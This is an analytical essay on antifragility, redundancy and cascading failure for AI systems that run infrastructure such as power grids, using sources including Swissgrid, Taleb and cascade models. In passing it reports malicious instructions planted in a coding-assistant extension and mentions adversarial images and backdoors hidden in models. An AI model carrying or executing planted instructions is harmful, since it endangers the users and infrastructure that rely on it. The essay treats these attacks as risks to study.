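# Antifragility in high-risk AI deployment: redundancy, backstops and cascading failure

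## High-risk AI in connected infrastructure

A high-risk AI system is one whose failure can seriously harm health, safety, rights or essential services. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase for a legal category with its own list of uses.) Many such systems work inside critical infrastructure, meaning the power grids, transport, hospitals, banks and communications networks that a country cannot do without for long. These services and the AI systems that help run them depend on each other, so a failure in one can bring down others. Engineers have long limited the damage with spare equipment, mechanisms that activate when normal control fails, and barriers that keep a fault local. A system is antifragile if it gains from stressors within some range while its worst loss stays bounded.

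Infrastructure companies have for years used AI to make predictions and spot anomalies, for example to detect intruders on their computer networks, according to a 2024 workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The newer kinds are generative AI, which produces text and code, and AI agents, which carry out actions on a user's request.

### Advice and direct control

Some AI systems advise a person, who then acts. Others act on equipment or markets directly. Electricity grids offer a well-documented case of each.

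The control room of TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, has an advice tool called GridOptions. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes it as one of the first AI-based tools of its kind in such a control room. GridOptions checks up to 24 hours ahead for congestion (lines or transformers that would have to carry more than their limit) and searches for ways to relieve it. It gives the operators several different remedies, with evidence for and against each, and an operator decides which to use. If GridOptions breaks down, the grid keeps running, but the operators lose some help.

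People oversee less well once an automated system has given them an answer, which makes a bad suggestion harder to reject. *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and the military on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Having a person in the chain therefore gives some protection, but less than their formal role implies.

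In Switzerland, an AI system now acts on the grid instead of only advising staff. Generation and consumption have to match at every moment to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When they don't, the grid operator buys control energy by paying power stations and others to produce more or less at short notice. According to Swissgrid (2026), the national operator, control-room staff used to judge how much to buy and in which market, often without time to study the data. Since May 2025, the Optimizer Autopilot has done most of this. It forecasts the coming imbalance with a machine-learning model, then searches for the cheapest mix of reserves to cover it and activates them automatically. Staff oversee the process and regularly check the results.

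Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a set of slides for companies that trade on the Swiss grid, reports that the autopilot performed 96% of balancing activations. The average error of the imbalance forecast was 51 megawatts, against 81 under the human operators, and projected annual costs were 198 million euros, against 256 million. The autopilot also takes more risk than the operators did, because it relies more on cheaper reserves and has to order energy in the opposite direction when the forecast is wrong. These counter-activations rose by about a tenth, which Swissgrid accepts because total costs still fall. For 2025 as a whole, Swissgrid (2026) reported that actual procurement costs fell from 684.5 million to 462.6 million Swiss francs. It attributed the drop mainly to better procurement processes and the autopilot together, so the autopilot's own share is unclear.

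The Swiss system went live in May 2024 as an advice tool, and the operators hardly used it. They had been activating control energy for decades and doubted that a machine would do better, and consulting it took time they did not have. Interns came into the control room to raise the usage rate. Then, between January and May 2025, the team turned the tool into an autopilot. At TenneT, Koster and colleagues observed that forecasts become more certain as the moment of action approaches, but the time to decide shrinks. The pressure to give AI direct control is therefore probably strongest for fast, frequent decisions, where a person who only monitors the system also has the least time to catch a mistake.

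Operators are taking different approaches. PJM, which runs a large part of the grid in the eastern United States, uses HyperQ, a Google tool, to check applications from new power plants for missing paperwork, and sees room for AI in forecasting, outage planning and operator training. But PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*: "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". The Swiss autopilot arguably doesn't amount to that either, since it controls only one function of the grid.

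British finance shows a similar mix of wide use and little autonomy. The main evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey of the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) puts overall use at 86%. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage, reports that about 80% of firms had deployed agents, 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. These numbers are rough because only about 100 firms completed the questionnaire, and they reported on themselves. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, which covers an earlier round of the survey, describes semi-autonomous systems that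 make a range of decisions alone but need a person for critical or ambiguous ones.

ARI reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use AI to look for abnormalities in medical images, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to predict flight delays. Researchers are also studying more active roles for AI. According to Enlit, which organises energy-industry events, the AI4REALNET research project is developing AI assistants for electricity grids, railways and air traffic management. People traditionally operate these networks, and researchers can simulate them. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), lists protecting telecoms networks, managing the energy grid and keeping transport safe among the functions for which AI is becoming essential.

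Nobody, including regulators, seems to have a full list of these uses. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to describe every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission's concerns included invented outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The utilities may struggle to comply. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, thinks most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

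### Why the systems depend on each other

A model in a data centre needs electricity and cooling for its processors, and telecom links to carry data in and results out. The company using the model often rents the computers from a cloud provider, so it is also exposed to that provider's problems. The power, water and telecom companies that the data centre relies on are adopting AI themselves, so the dependencies "run both ways", as Pendleton and colleagues write.

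ARI describes the weak points on the AI side. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. The large transformers that serve them are hard to replace, so an attack on one could put a site out of action for months. Even data centres that are far apart send their traffic through a small number of internet exchange points, the buildings where networks hand data to each other. Fibre cables, power lines and roads often share the same corridor, so a single storm or excavation accident can cut several at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. A generator solves only the power problem, because a data centre with a severed cable still cannot deliver its service.

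Failures can also spread from data centres to the grid. Large sites cluster in a few regions, and their protective controls may disconnect them during a grid disturbance. If many disconnect together, the grid suddenly has far more generation than load, and the whole region can become unstable. ARI has a reason to stress this danger because it wants the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, but the mechanism is ordinary grid physics. Data centres also face deliberate attack. According to the same paper, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

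Other connections are not physical. Two banks, for example, may use the same model from the same supplier. In the British survey, as 凤凰网 reports it, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their third-party systems, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A faulty update from a shared supplier could make many firms miscalculate their risks at the same time.

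Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a failed model might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where it might cause a power cut. The contrast is fair for one bank but less convincing for fifty banks that share a supplier, because one fault could affect them all. ARI describes a near miss in July 2025 that gives an idea of the scale. An attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant, an extension with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

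### Basic terms

A *stressor* is a fault, overload, attack or unfamiliar situation that tests a system. In November 2025 the Swiss autopilot's engineers were preparing for one, a new price rule due on 1 January 2026. Under the rule, traders could earn money by helping to offset the grid's overall imbalance. The autopilot would forecast a shortfall and order energy to cover it, some traders would respond to the same shortfall, and the combined correction would be too large. The model had learned from two years of data in which traders had no such incentive, so Swissgrid did not expect it to predict their reaction. The engineers planned to combine it with a second model, trained on recent data, and to add monitoring and alarms.

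*Robustness* means keeping performance steady under disturbances of a known or bounded kind. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that small mismatches between generation and consumption are normal. The grid is robust to them because the operator continuously evens them out. *Resilience* means recovering the earlier level of service after a shock. If a storm brings down a line and cuts power to a town, but crews restore it by evening, the town's grid was resilient to the storm but not robust to it.

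*Redundancy* means having more than one way to perform a function, so that the function continues if one fails. Grid operators test for it with an N−1 calculation, in which they remove one line or transformer at a time from a computer model of the grid and check whether the rest can carry the load.

A *backstop* is a mechanism that takes over or stops the system when its normal controls fail. A *safe state* is a condition that limits harm, such as being stopped, disconnected or on fixed settings. A data centre's protective controls are a backstop that puts the site into a safe state by disconnecting it from a disturbed grid and running it on its own generators. This state may still endanger the data centre's neighbours, because the sudden loss of load can destabilise the regional grid and cut power to hospitals and telephone exchanges. That would be a *cascading failure*, in which one failure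 causes others in the components or networks that depend on the first.

*Failure isolation* is design that keeps a failure inside one part of a system. For example, a circuit breaker can cut off a damaged cable while the next street stays lit. But the barriers that contain a failure also block help from other parts of the system. The US grid consists of loosely connected regions, and ARI notes that a region short of generation therefore cannot easily draw power from the others.

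### An invented grid operator

The following example is invented. A regional grid operator has moved its demand forecasting to the cloud and lets the AI there send dispatch instructions, the orders that tell each power station how much to produce. Its parts, with what each one needs, are these:

1. **Meters** at substations and power stations measure the flow of electricity. They need the telecom network to send their readings.
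2. **The telecom network** carries the readings to the cloud site. It needs power from the regional grid, and its batteries last a few hours.
3. **The cloud site** runs the AI. It needs power from the same grid, for cooling as well as for the computers, and it has generators with a limited supply of fuel.
4. **The AI** forecasts demand and works out the dispatch instructions. It needs the cloud site, fresh readings and a weather forecast.
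5. **The telecom network**, again, carries the instructions to the power stations.
6. **The power stations** adjust their output. They need the instructions to arrive on time and to be right.
7. **The grid** delivers the electricity to homes, hospitals, railways and banks, and also to the telecom network and the cloud site. It needs the power stations to match demand.

Control room staff watch all this on screens and can telephone a power station to overrule an instruction. Both the screens and the telephones use the telecom network.

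The last item in the list feeds the second and the third, so the chain is a loop. The loop does no harm on an ordinary day, but if supply runs short in the cloud site's district, the operator may lose its forecast, and perhaps its telephones, just when it has to ration power. The batteries and generators delay this loss but don't remove the loop. A failure can also start without an outage. If the AI forecasts too little demand for a cold evening, the region can be short of electricity by six o'clock even though the cloud site is running, every message arrives, and the power stations do as instructed.

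## What antifragility means and how it differs from robustness

Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the word "antifragility" in a short essay, *Antifragility* (2011). He described the opposite of a parcel of glasses labelled "fragile" as a parcel labelled "please mishandle", because its contents tend to benefit from shocks. Most people would instead choose a parcel that survives anything, but such a parcel is only robust. An antifragile thing benefits from shocks on average, so it can still lose from a particular one.

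*Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2023) traces the idea of antifragility to financial derivatives. The simplest case is an option, a contract that gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a fixed price. The buyer can lose only what the option cost, while the possible gain grows with the size of the price move. An option is therefore worth more when markets become more volatile.

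Robustness is a more modest aim than antifragility, because a robust system at best loses nothing from a disturbance and does not gain from it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by a working group from the aviation, car and railway industries, expresses robustness for a machine-learning model *f* and an input *x* as *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) for every disturbance *r* smaller than some limit ε. The model's answer must stay the same when the input changes a little. Somebody has to choose ε and decide how to measure the size of a change, which is hard for images.

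### Harm that accelerates

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, put the idea into mathematical form. They begin with a threshold K, such as the level of damage at which a cup breaks. Outcomes are numbers, and low numbers are bad. Take the average shortfall below some central value Ω, and count every outcome above Ω as zero. This average, *s*⁻, measures how widely the bad outcomes spread. Then take only the part of it that comes from outcomes worse than K:

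ξ(K) = ∫ (Ω − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*, over all *x* below K,

where *f* is now the probability density of the outcomes. Fragility at K is the rate at which ξ grows as *s*⁻ grows, ∂ξ/∂*s*⁻. If it equals 0.5, each extra unit of average shortfall adds half a unit beyond the threshold. Robustness is a ceiling on the same quantity: a system is "*b*-robust" if its fragility is at most *b* at K and at every worse level.

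A system can be robust up to its design limit and very fragile past it. Taleb and Douady give bridges, nuclear plants and bank balance sheets as examples. If engineers design a bridge for storms up to a certain strength and underestimate how often stronger storms occur, they also underestimate the chance of collapse. The N−1 calculation for power grids has a similar weakness, because customers' safety may depend on how often two lines fail together.

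Hardly anyone knows the full probability distribution of blackout losses, so this definition would be difficult to use directly. Taleb and Douady get round the problem with a theorem about how fragility passes from a stressor to an outcome. Write the outcome as φ(X), where X is the stressor, again with low values bad. The outcome is more fragile than the stressor itself if and only if

∫ H(*x*) φ″(*x*) d*x* < 0, over all *x* below Ω.

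The second derivative φ″ describes how the curve bends. It is negative where losses accelerate, meaning each further unit of stress adds a larger loss than the last. H is a weight that depends on K. When K is far enough below the centre (about 1.6 standard deviations for a bell curve), H is positive deep in the tail and turns negative near the centre. So if losses accelerate in the tail and grow in proportion to stress elsewhere, the outcome must be more fragile than the stressor. An engineer can then detect fragility from the shape of the response, without knowing how likely each storm is.

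Taleb and Douady also argue that, for anything that has lasted, harm must grow faster than the size of the shock. The Earth has close to 8,000 earthquakes below magnitude 2 every day. If damage were proportional to the size of a shock, these would have worn out every house by now. This argument is weaker for AI, because a system that went live last year has not had to survive for long. Harm also does not always grow with the size of the disturbance. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* recounts a 2014 result by Szegedy and colleagues, who made a neural network label a picture an ostrich by adding noise that no human could see. Accelerating harm makes sense for stressors with a natural scale, such as electricity demand or wind speed, but it is much less clear what "more stress" would mean for a picture or a sentence.

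### Why the loss needs a limit

Taleb and Douady sort all payoffs into four types by the size of the possible losses and gains. The last column gives simple illustrations.

| Type | Possible losses | Possible gains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile (1) | Large | Large | Buying shares with borrowed money |
| Fragile (2) | Large | Small | Selling disaster insurance for small premiums |
| Robust | Small | Small | A bet with a fixed stake and a fixed prize |
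| Antifragile | Small | Large | Buying an option |

The first type can gain a great deal from volatility, but it doesn't count as antifragile because volatility can also ruin it. Suppose a gambler's wealth triples half the time and disappears half the time. The average gain is 50% a round, but after ten rounds only one gambler in 1,024 has any money left. A power company or a hospital is in a similar position, because good average performance doesn't help patients who died in a bad year.

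Taleb and Douady's definition of antifragility has two conditions. The payoff must be *b*-robust below the centre, since, as Taleb and West put it, "to do well one must first survive". It must also respond to extra spread at least as strongly as the stressor does, after an adjustment for scale, over a stated range above the centre. Antifragility is therefore not fragility with the sign changed, and no single number can measure it.

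### A test with three points

Taleb and West use a much simpler test, which needs the harm at only three levels of stress. If *h*(*x*) is the harm at stress *x*, compare an uneven pair of days with two even ones:

[*h*(*x* + *d*) + *h*(*x* − *d*)] / 2 − *h*(*x*).

When *h* measures harm as a positive number, a positive result means that variation hurts and the system is locally fragile, while a negative result means that variation helps and the system is locally antifragile. If *h* measures a benefit, the signs swap.

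The convention needs care because the formulas in Taleb and West contradict each other. Their definition of fragility is the expression above, with *f* for *h* and λ for *d*. For small *d*, *h*(*x* ± *d*) ≈ *h*(*x*) ± *d h*′(*x*) + (*d*²/2) *h*″(*x*), so the first-derivative terms cancel, leaving plus (*d*²/2) *h*″(*x*). Three of the paper's equations have a minus there, which remains in the version published in *Entropy*. Anyone who used those equations would label accelerating harm antifragile. Taleb and West also mistakenly write that a convex response (one that curves upwards) produces a left-tailed distribution of outcomes. *Antifragile control systems in neuronal processing* makes the same statement but correctly says "right-tailed", because an upward curve stretches the high values. If those values are harm, the long right tail consists of disasters.

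If harm is the square of stress, *h*(*x*) = *x*², two days at stress 10 cause a total harm of 200, while one day at 5 and one at 15 cause 250. With a backstop that caps each day's harm at 150, the second total falls to 175, and the uneven days cause less harm than the steady ones.

| | No backstop | Harm capped at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Harm at 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Harm at 15 | 225 | 150 |
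| Average at 5 and 15 | 125 | 87.5 |
| Average minus harm at 10 | +25 | −12.5 |

The backstop turns variation from harmful to helpful, because it makes the bad day less harmful and leaves the good day as good as before. But the system has not learned from either day, so if the same two days come again next week, they will do the same harm.

The result also depends on the size of the variation. At 8 and 12, harm is 64 and 144, both below the cap, and the average is 104. The same system at the same average stress is therefore fragile to small swings and antifragile to large ones. The sign changes when *d* is about 2.9. Because the comparison holds average stress fixed, the negative result doesn't mean that stress is good for the system, and harm is still lowest on a day with no stress.

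This test is easier to pass than it looks. Taleb and West point out that any smooth response with a ceiling must flatten as it approaches the ceiling, so variation there lowers the average response. When the response is harm, a lower average is a benefit, so any working cap on harm should make a system look antifragile near the cap. Taleb and Douady's two conditions are stricter, and the capped system fails them. Its gains are limited because harm cannot fall below zero, and they shrink as stress falls. Reducing stress from 10 to 5 prevents 75 units of harm, while reducing it from 5 to 0 prevents only 25. The system therefore belongs under "robust" in the table of payoffs.

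The cap on harm also has to hold in practice, and it may increase harm to others. Taleb and Douady count an insured house as robust, on the assumption that the insurer cannot fail. A data centre that disconnects from a disturbed grid caps its own harm but may increase the neighbourhood's. The test can therefore give opposite answers for the data centre and the region, so anyone who uses it has to decide whose harm *h* measures.

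In medicine, the variation can be deliberate. Taleb and West suggest that a doctor could replace two equal doses of a cancer drug with one of 120% and one of 80%, if the larger dose adds more benefit than the smaller one loses. They also cite research on ventilators, where constant high pressure harms patients but occasional spikes can reopen collapsed air sacs in the lungs. In both cases, variation helps only within some range of doses or pressures.

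### Stress tests for banks and budgets

Taleb, Elie Canetti and colleagues turned the three-point test into a procedure for stress tests in a 2012 International Monetary Fund working paper. As Taleb and Douady describe it, an analyst first varies each input that matters to the result and checks whether the existing risk assessment treats that input as uncertain. If it doesn't, the analyst declares the risk badly mismeasured and stops. Otherwise, the analyst averages the results at a higher and a lower value of the input and divides that average by the result at the central value. A ratio near 1 means that the system is insensitive to this variation. The analyst flags ratios well away from 1.

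Their worked example is a government that expects 9% unemployment and therefore a budget deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. Those two deficits average 312.5 billion, so the ratio of the average to the forecast is about 1.56. Even if unemployment averages exactly 9%, the forecast is too low by 112.5 billion because the government has treated an uncertain number as certain.

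A bank that reports its losses for a 15% fall in the stock market can be tested for fragility by repeating the calculation at 10% and 20%. If the bank's position worsens more between 15% and 20% than it improves between 15% and 10%, it probably has hidden losses in larger falls. The bank Dexia ran into financial distress a few days after passing a stress test. A similar test for an airport is to raise and lower traffic by 10% and see whether average travel times go up. If they do, the airport has too little slack.

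This would be easy to do for an AI system that runs a grid, because the operator could feed it demand 10% above and 10% below the forecast in a simulator. The ratio would often be undefined, since the expected power cut on a normal day is zero, but the difference would still be usable. If demand 10% above forecast leaves 500 megawatt-hours undelivered, and demand at forecast or 10% below it leaves none, the average of the high and low cases is 250 megawatt-hours, compared with 0 at forecast.

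Taleb and Douady say that their method outperforms value-at-risk and conventional stress tests, but they give no data for the comparison. They acknowledge that the method cannot detect an important variable that the model leaves out. For example, an operator who varies demand, wind and fuel prices will learn nothing about a telephone network that fails in the same hour as the cloud site.

### A gap that shrinks with learning

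The 2021 *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* quotes Taleb's definition of antifragility and says its working group knew of no AI model that met it. Some people had argued that deep learning is antifragile because it uses randomness in training, but the paper calls such claims debatable or incomplete. It covers only models that finish learning before deployment, which cannot improve after a shock. Still, it expresses hope that engineers will design more antifragile systems in the long run.

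Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, offer a definition of antifragility centred on learning. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one after another. It has a set of states and actions, probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward from following it. For a power grid, the states might include demand and which lines are working, and the actions would be the orders to power stations.

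This model has two versions, the real environment and the environment as the developers or the AI system understand it, in which some probabilities and rewards are wrong. Jin and Lee base these errors on human biases, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains and often underestimate rare events. The *robustness gap* is the difference in real-environment value between the best policy and the policy that looks best in the flawed version. If the best policy is worth 100 in reality and the chosen one is worth 60, the gap is 40.

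Two loops are meant to close this gap. In the fast loop, the system improves its policy inside the current model. In the slow loop, people revise the model itself when an attack or an unfamiliar situation proves it wrong. The invented grid operator could run the fast loop every night by testing dispatch rules in a simulator. The slow loop would run perhaps a few times a year, for example when engineers add the possibility that the telephones and the cloud site fail together. Improving the dispatch rules in the old simulator won't prepare the operator for an event the simulator leaves out.

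Jin and Lee average the gap within each turn of the slow loop and then over all *T* turns so far. A system is antifragile if this average falls as *T* grows, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if it rises. They think the average rarely stays level because new threats keep accumulating.

The running average can keep falling even when the gap is growing. Suppose the gaps after four successive updates are 10, 2, 4 and 5. The running averages are 10, 6, 5.3 and 5.25. They fall every time, so the system counts as antifragile, although its gap has more than doubled since the second update. Checking the latest gap as well would reveal this increase.

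Measurement is also hard because nobody knows the best policy in the real environment. Jin and Lee suggest detailed simulations and statistical estimates, and they allow comparison with the best model people can feasibly build instead of with reality. This is practical, but it weakens the definition because an event missing from both models adds nothing to the measured gap, even though the concept is meant to address such events.

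### Whether catastrophic surprises are inevitable

Jin and Lee claim that complex AI systems will inevitably have catastrophic failures, which they call black swans, Taleb's term for rare, severe events that nobody anticipated. They base this claim on theorems adapted from an earlier paper by Lee and others. In an environment with only two states or only one step, there is never a gap between the policy that looks best and the one that is best. In any environment with at least three states and two steps, some wrong probabilities and rewards make the policy that looks best catastrophically bad in reality.

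"One can construct" is weak support for "inevitable". For any town with enough streets, somebody could draw a map that sends drivers into the river, but the map in a particular car may not be that one.

They also derive a lower bound on the gap, which holds under three conditions:

1. The truly best policy looks about right in the flawed model. Its value there is within ε of its real value.
2. The chosen policy looks very wrong. Its value in the model differs from its real value by at least *c*.
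3. In the model, the chosen policy beats the truly best one by at most δ.

If *c* is larger than δ + ε, the gap is at least *c* − (δ + ε). For example, if the model estimates the value of the policy really worth 100 at 98, ε is 2. If the model ranks another policy higher, at 101, δ is 3. If that other policy is really worth 60, *c* is 41. The gap must then be at least 41 − 5 = 36, and it is actually 100 − 60 = 40.

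The algebra is sound, but the result depends mostly on the second condition, which assumes that the system has chosen a policy its model is badly wrong about. Jin and Lee justify this assumption by referring back to the theorem about constructed cases. They add that the mismatch grows with the probability of the rare disaster and with how badly the system misjudges it. If the system doesn't misjudge it at all, this argument gives no gap.

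Two of their other arguments don't depend on the theorems. The first is that researchers disagree about how likely extreme AI risks are, so at least one camp must be wrong. That is true, but an operator can't learn from this which camp's beliefs its own system relies on. The second argument, from the history of attacks on machine learning, is better evidence. People thought several kinds of attack were impractical until somebody demonstrated them, first with tiny changes to images, then with altered physical objects and backdoors hidden in models.

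If the risk of disaster stayed constant, a disaster would be nearly certain over a long enough period. With a 1% chance each year, the chance of at least one disaster is 26% over 30 years and 63% over a century. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a disaster stays below 2%. Whether disaster is inevitable therefore depends partly on how fast people learn, and Jin and Lee want to improve that. The evidence supports the more modest claim that nobody can rule out a catastrophic surprise in advance, and that passing a fixed set of tests doesn't prove one won't happen.

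### Where the definitions disagree

The system with the backstop passes the three-point test but fails Jin and Lee's test. Its policy never changes, so its gap stays the same in a stable environment.

The opposite case is a forecasting model that retrains every month on a year of mild weather. Its forecasts improve and its gap falls, so it is antifragile by Jin and Lee's definition, even though it has faced no stressor. It fails the three-point test if large forecast errors still do disproportionate harm. Jin and Lee write that each new stressor should expand a system's capacity to adapt, but their formal definition is based only on change over time, not on stressors.

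In *Preparing for Black Swans*, Jin (2024) defined a system as antifragile if its regret grows less than proportionally with the variability of its environment. Regret is the difference between the system's losses and those of the best sequence of decisions. If regret grows with the square root of variability, for instance, four times the variability brings twice the regret. Total regret still rises with variability, only more slowly, which is hardly what Taleb meant by a gain. Even this may be impossible against an adversary, because known results show that no method can keep up when the best decision moves unpredictably enough. Jin replied that real systems such as power grids obey physical laws, which give a learner something to exploit. Jin also warned that a model that assumes smooth, predictable change could exclude the surprises it is meant to prepare for.

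Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath (2018), in *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, defined antifragility for robots that plan their actions. A plan is fragile if a hazard, such as an oil spill on the floor, can leave the robot with no way to reach its goal. It is robust if it avoids the places where the hazard occurs, and resilient if the robot can always find another way afterwards. The robot as a whole is antifragile if, whenever it is fragile to a hazard, it eventually becomes robust or resilient to it. By this definition, a robot that was never fragile also counts as antifragile. The robot in their design learns only in a limited sense, by unlocking actions that its designers had installed but kept hidden. Mujumdar and colleagues defend this as realistic because planning with every action all the time takes a lot of computation.

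Of these definitions, only Taleb and Douady's limits the worst loss. Jin acknowledged in 2024 that such a limit could improve the regret definition, but Jin and Lee did not add one a year later. The omission is serious for infrastructure because the average loss can fall while the worst losses grow. Suppose engineers test a system on 100 scenarios and find a gap of 10 in each. After an update, the gap is 4 in 99 scenarios and 304 in the last one. The average has fallen from 10 to 7, but the worst case is about 30 times as bad. The system is antifragile by the regret definition, even though its worst failure could now black out a region.

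A definition of antifragility suitable for infrastructure has to combine Taleb and Douady's limit on the worst loss with Jin and Lee's improvement over time. The improvement must also come from the stressor. Engineers could test this by training one copy of a model on data from a disturbance and another on the same amount of ordinary data, then trying both on a new disturbance. If the first copy does better, it gained from the stress, whereas equal improvement would mean that ordinary data helped just as much.

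### Objections to the concept

Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, conclude that antifragility "does not exist per se" and is a misleading concept. In their view, the systems Taleb calls antifragile benefit from particular stressors but remain vulnerable to others. Their main example is the put option, a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price. When the asset crashes, the asset's owner loses money and the put's owner makes a large profit. But the put loses its value if the market stays calm, and it is worth nothing if the seller goes bankrupt.

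Kovalenko and Sornette's description is accurate, but the formal definition of antifragility already allows for it. Taleb and West write that antifragility holds only for a specific range of variation and with respect to a single random variable. For example, a put option is antifragile with respect to the asset's price, but this implies nothing about the seller's solvency. Kovalenko and Sornette's objection does hold against looser uses of the term. Calling a power grid "antifragile" means little without specifying the stressor, the range and the kind of harm, since grid software could learn from every heatwave and be no safer against a cyberattack.

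Kovalenko and Sornette also argue that many antifragile systems are much less productive than fragile or resilient ones. This objection is harder to answer, because protection against rare losses costs money in ordinary years, and a company that competes on price may not be able to afford it. As they acknowledge, whether the protection is worth the money depends on what the system is for. More fragility is reasonable in a music-streaming service than in a hospital's power supply.

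They also object that the word is unnecessary because resilience already includes adaptation. They distinguish four levels of resilience. The first is how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, and the second is how large a disturbance it can take and still return. The third is whether it stays within the limits it needs to keep functioning, with outside management if necessary. The fourth is whether it adapts or even transforms itself under stress. They also measure a shock by how far performance drops, how long the drop takes, what level performance recovers to, and how long the recovery takes. The recovered level can be higher than the original one. A hospital network that falls to 60% of normal service and comes back at 105% would count as resilient on this account, and Taleb would presumably call it antifragile.

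The dispute is partly about words. The ecology paper *Ecosystem antifragility* uses "resilience" narrowly, for systems that tolerate stress and remain the same, and says that living systems do more than this. Taleb and West complain that people use "resilience" sometimes for resistance to stressors and sometimes for gains from them. A regulator who asks whether a network is resilient needs to know whether the answer means that it recovered from stress or that it improved, because a company needs different evidence for each. Using "resilience" for recovery and "antifragility" for improvement makes this clear, but anyone who prefers the broad sense of "resilience" can make the same distinction with Kovalenko and Sornette's four numbers.

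Aven (2015) concluded in *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications* that the concept makes an important contribution to ordinary risk analysis, because it draws attention to how risk and performance change over time and to the need for some variation and uncertainty now in order to perform well later. An analyst who scores two systems on a single date could rate their risk as equal, even though one learns from its small failures and the other only repairs them.

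## How a failure spreads between interdependent networks

An antifragile system needs a limit on its worst loss, and in connected infrastructure that limit depends on how far a failure can spread. A power grid and its communications network depend on each other, so a failure in either can spread to the other and then cause further, larger failures in the first.

### The cascade model

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built a simple model of this. Network A could be a power grid, with power stations as its nodes, and network B the computers that control it. Both have the same number of nodes, and links join the nodes within each network at random. Each node in A also depends on one node in B, and that node depends on it in return. A node works only if its partner works and if it still belongs to the largest connected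 cluster in its own network. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The loss breaks A into pieces. Every node outside the largest piece stops working.
3. The partners of those nodes in B stop working too.
4. B now breaks into pieces of its own. Everything outside its largest piece stops, along with the partners in A.
5. A is smaller than before and may break up further, so the process repeats until nothing more falls off.

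The mathematics is short when the links are fully random. Call the average number of links per node *k*, and the share of nodes that survive the initial failure *p*. In a single network, let *S* be the share of the survivors that belong to the main cluster. A node is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it, which gives

*S* = 1 − e^(−*kpS*), with a share *pS* of all the original nodes still working.

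For two dependent networks, a neighbour helps only if it belongs to the main cluster in both, so *S* appears squared:

*S* = 1 − e^(−*kpS*²), with a share *pS*² still working.

The square changes how the system collapses. When *S* is small, the right-hand side of the first equation is roughly *kpS*. A tiny cluster can therefore sustain itself as long as *kp* is above 1, and the network fades out gradually as *p* falls towards 1/*k*. In the second equation the right-hand side is roughly *kpS*², which is far smaller than *S* when *S* is small. No tiny cluster can sustain itself, so the pair either keeps a large cluster or has none. Buldyrev and colleagues put the threshold at *p* = 2.4554/*k*. (Their abstract prints the constant as 2.445, but the derivation gives 2.4554.)

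When nodes have four links on average, a single network breaks up after losing 75% of its nodes, and the pair breaks up after losing about 39%. At the threshold, about 31% of the pair's nodes still work, but a slightly larger initial loss leaves no main cluster. A single network that lost the same 39% would still have about 54% of its nodes working.

The equations also give the size of the working cluster at each stage. Here an odd-numbered stage is a break-up of A and an even-numbered one a break-up of B, again with four links per node:

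| Stage | Working after an initial loss of 35% | Working after an initial loss of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 4 | 47% | 36% |
| 8 | 46% | 30% |
| 12 | 46% | 22% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

With five percentage points more initial damage, the system collapses completely instead of keeping nearly half its nodes. In the right-hand column, the second stage removes about nine percentage points and the eighth only about one and a half, so somebody watching would probably think the cascade was dying out. After that, the losses grow again. Buldyrev and colleagues show that the cascade takes more stages the closer the initial loss is to the threshold.

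These results are exact only for infinitely large networks. In a finite network, the threshold becomes a range in which the same initial loss sometimes leaves a working cluster and sometimes destroys everything. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review of this research, reproduces simulations with 128,000 nodes that end in one of these two ways, with no outcomes in between. A national grid has far fewer large power stations than that, so its range would be wider, and an engineer could not take a safe limit directly from the formula.

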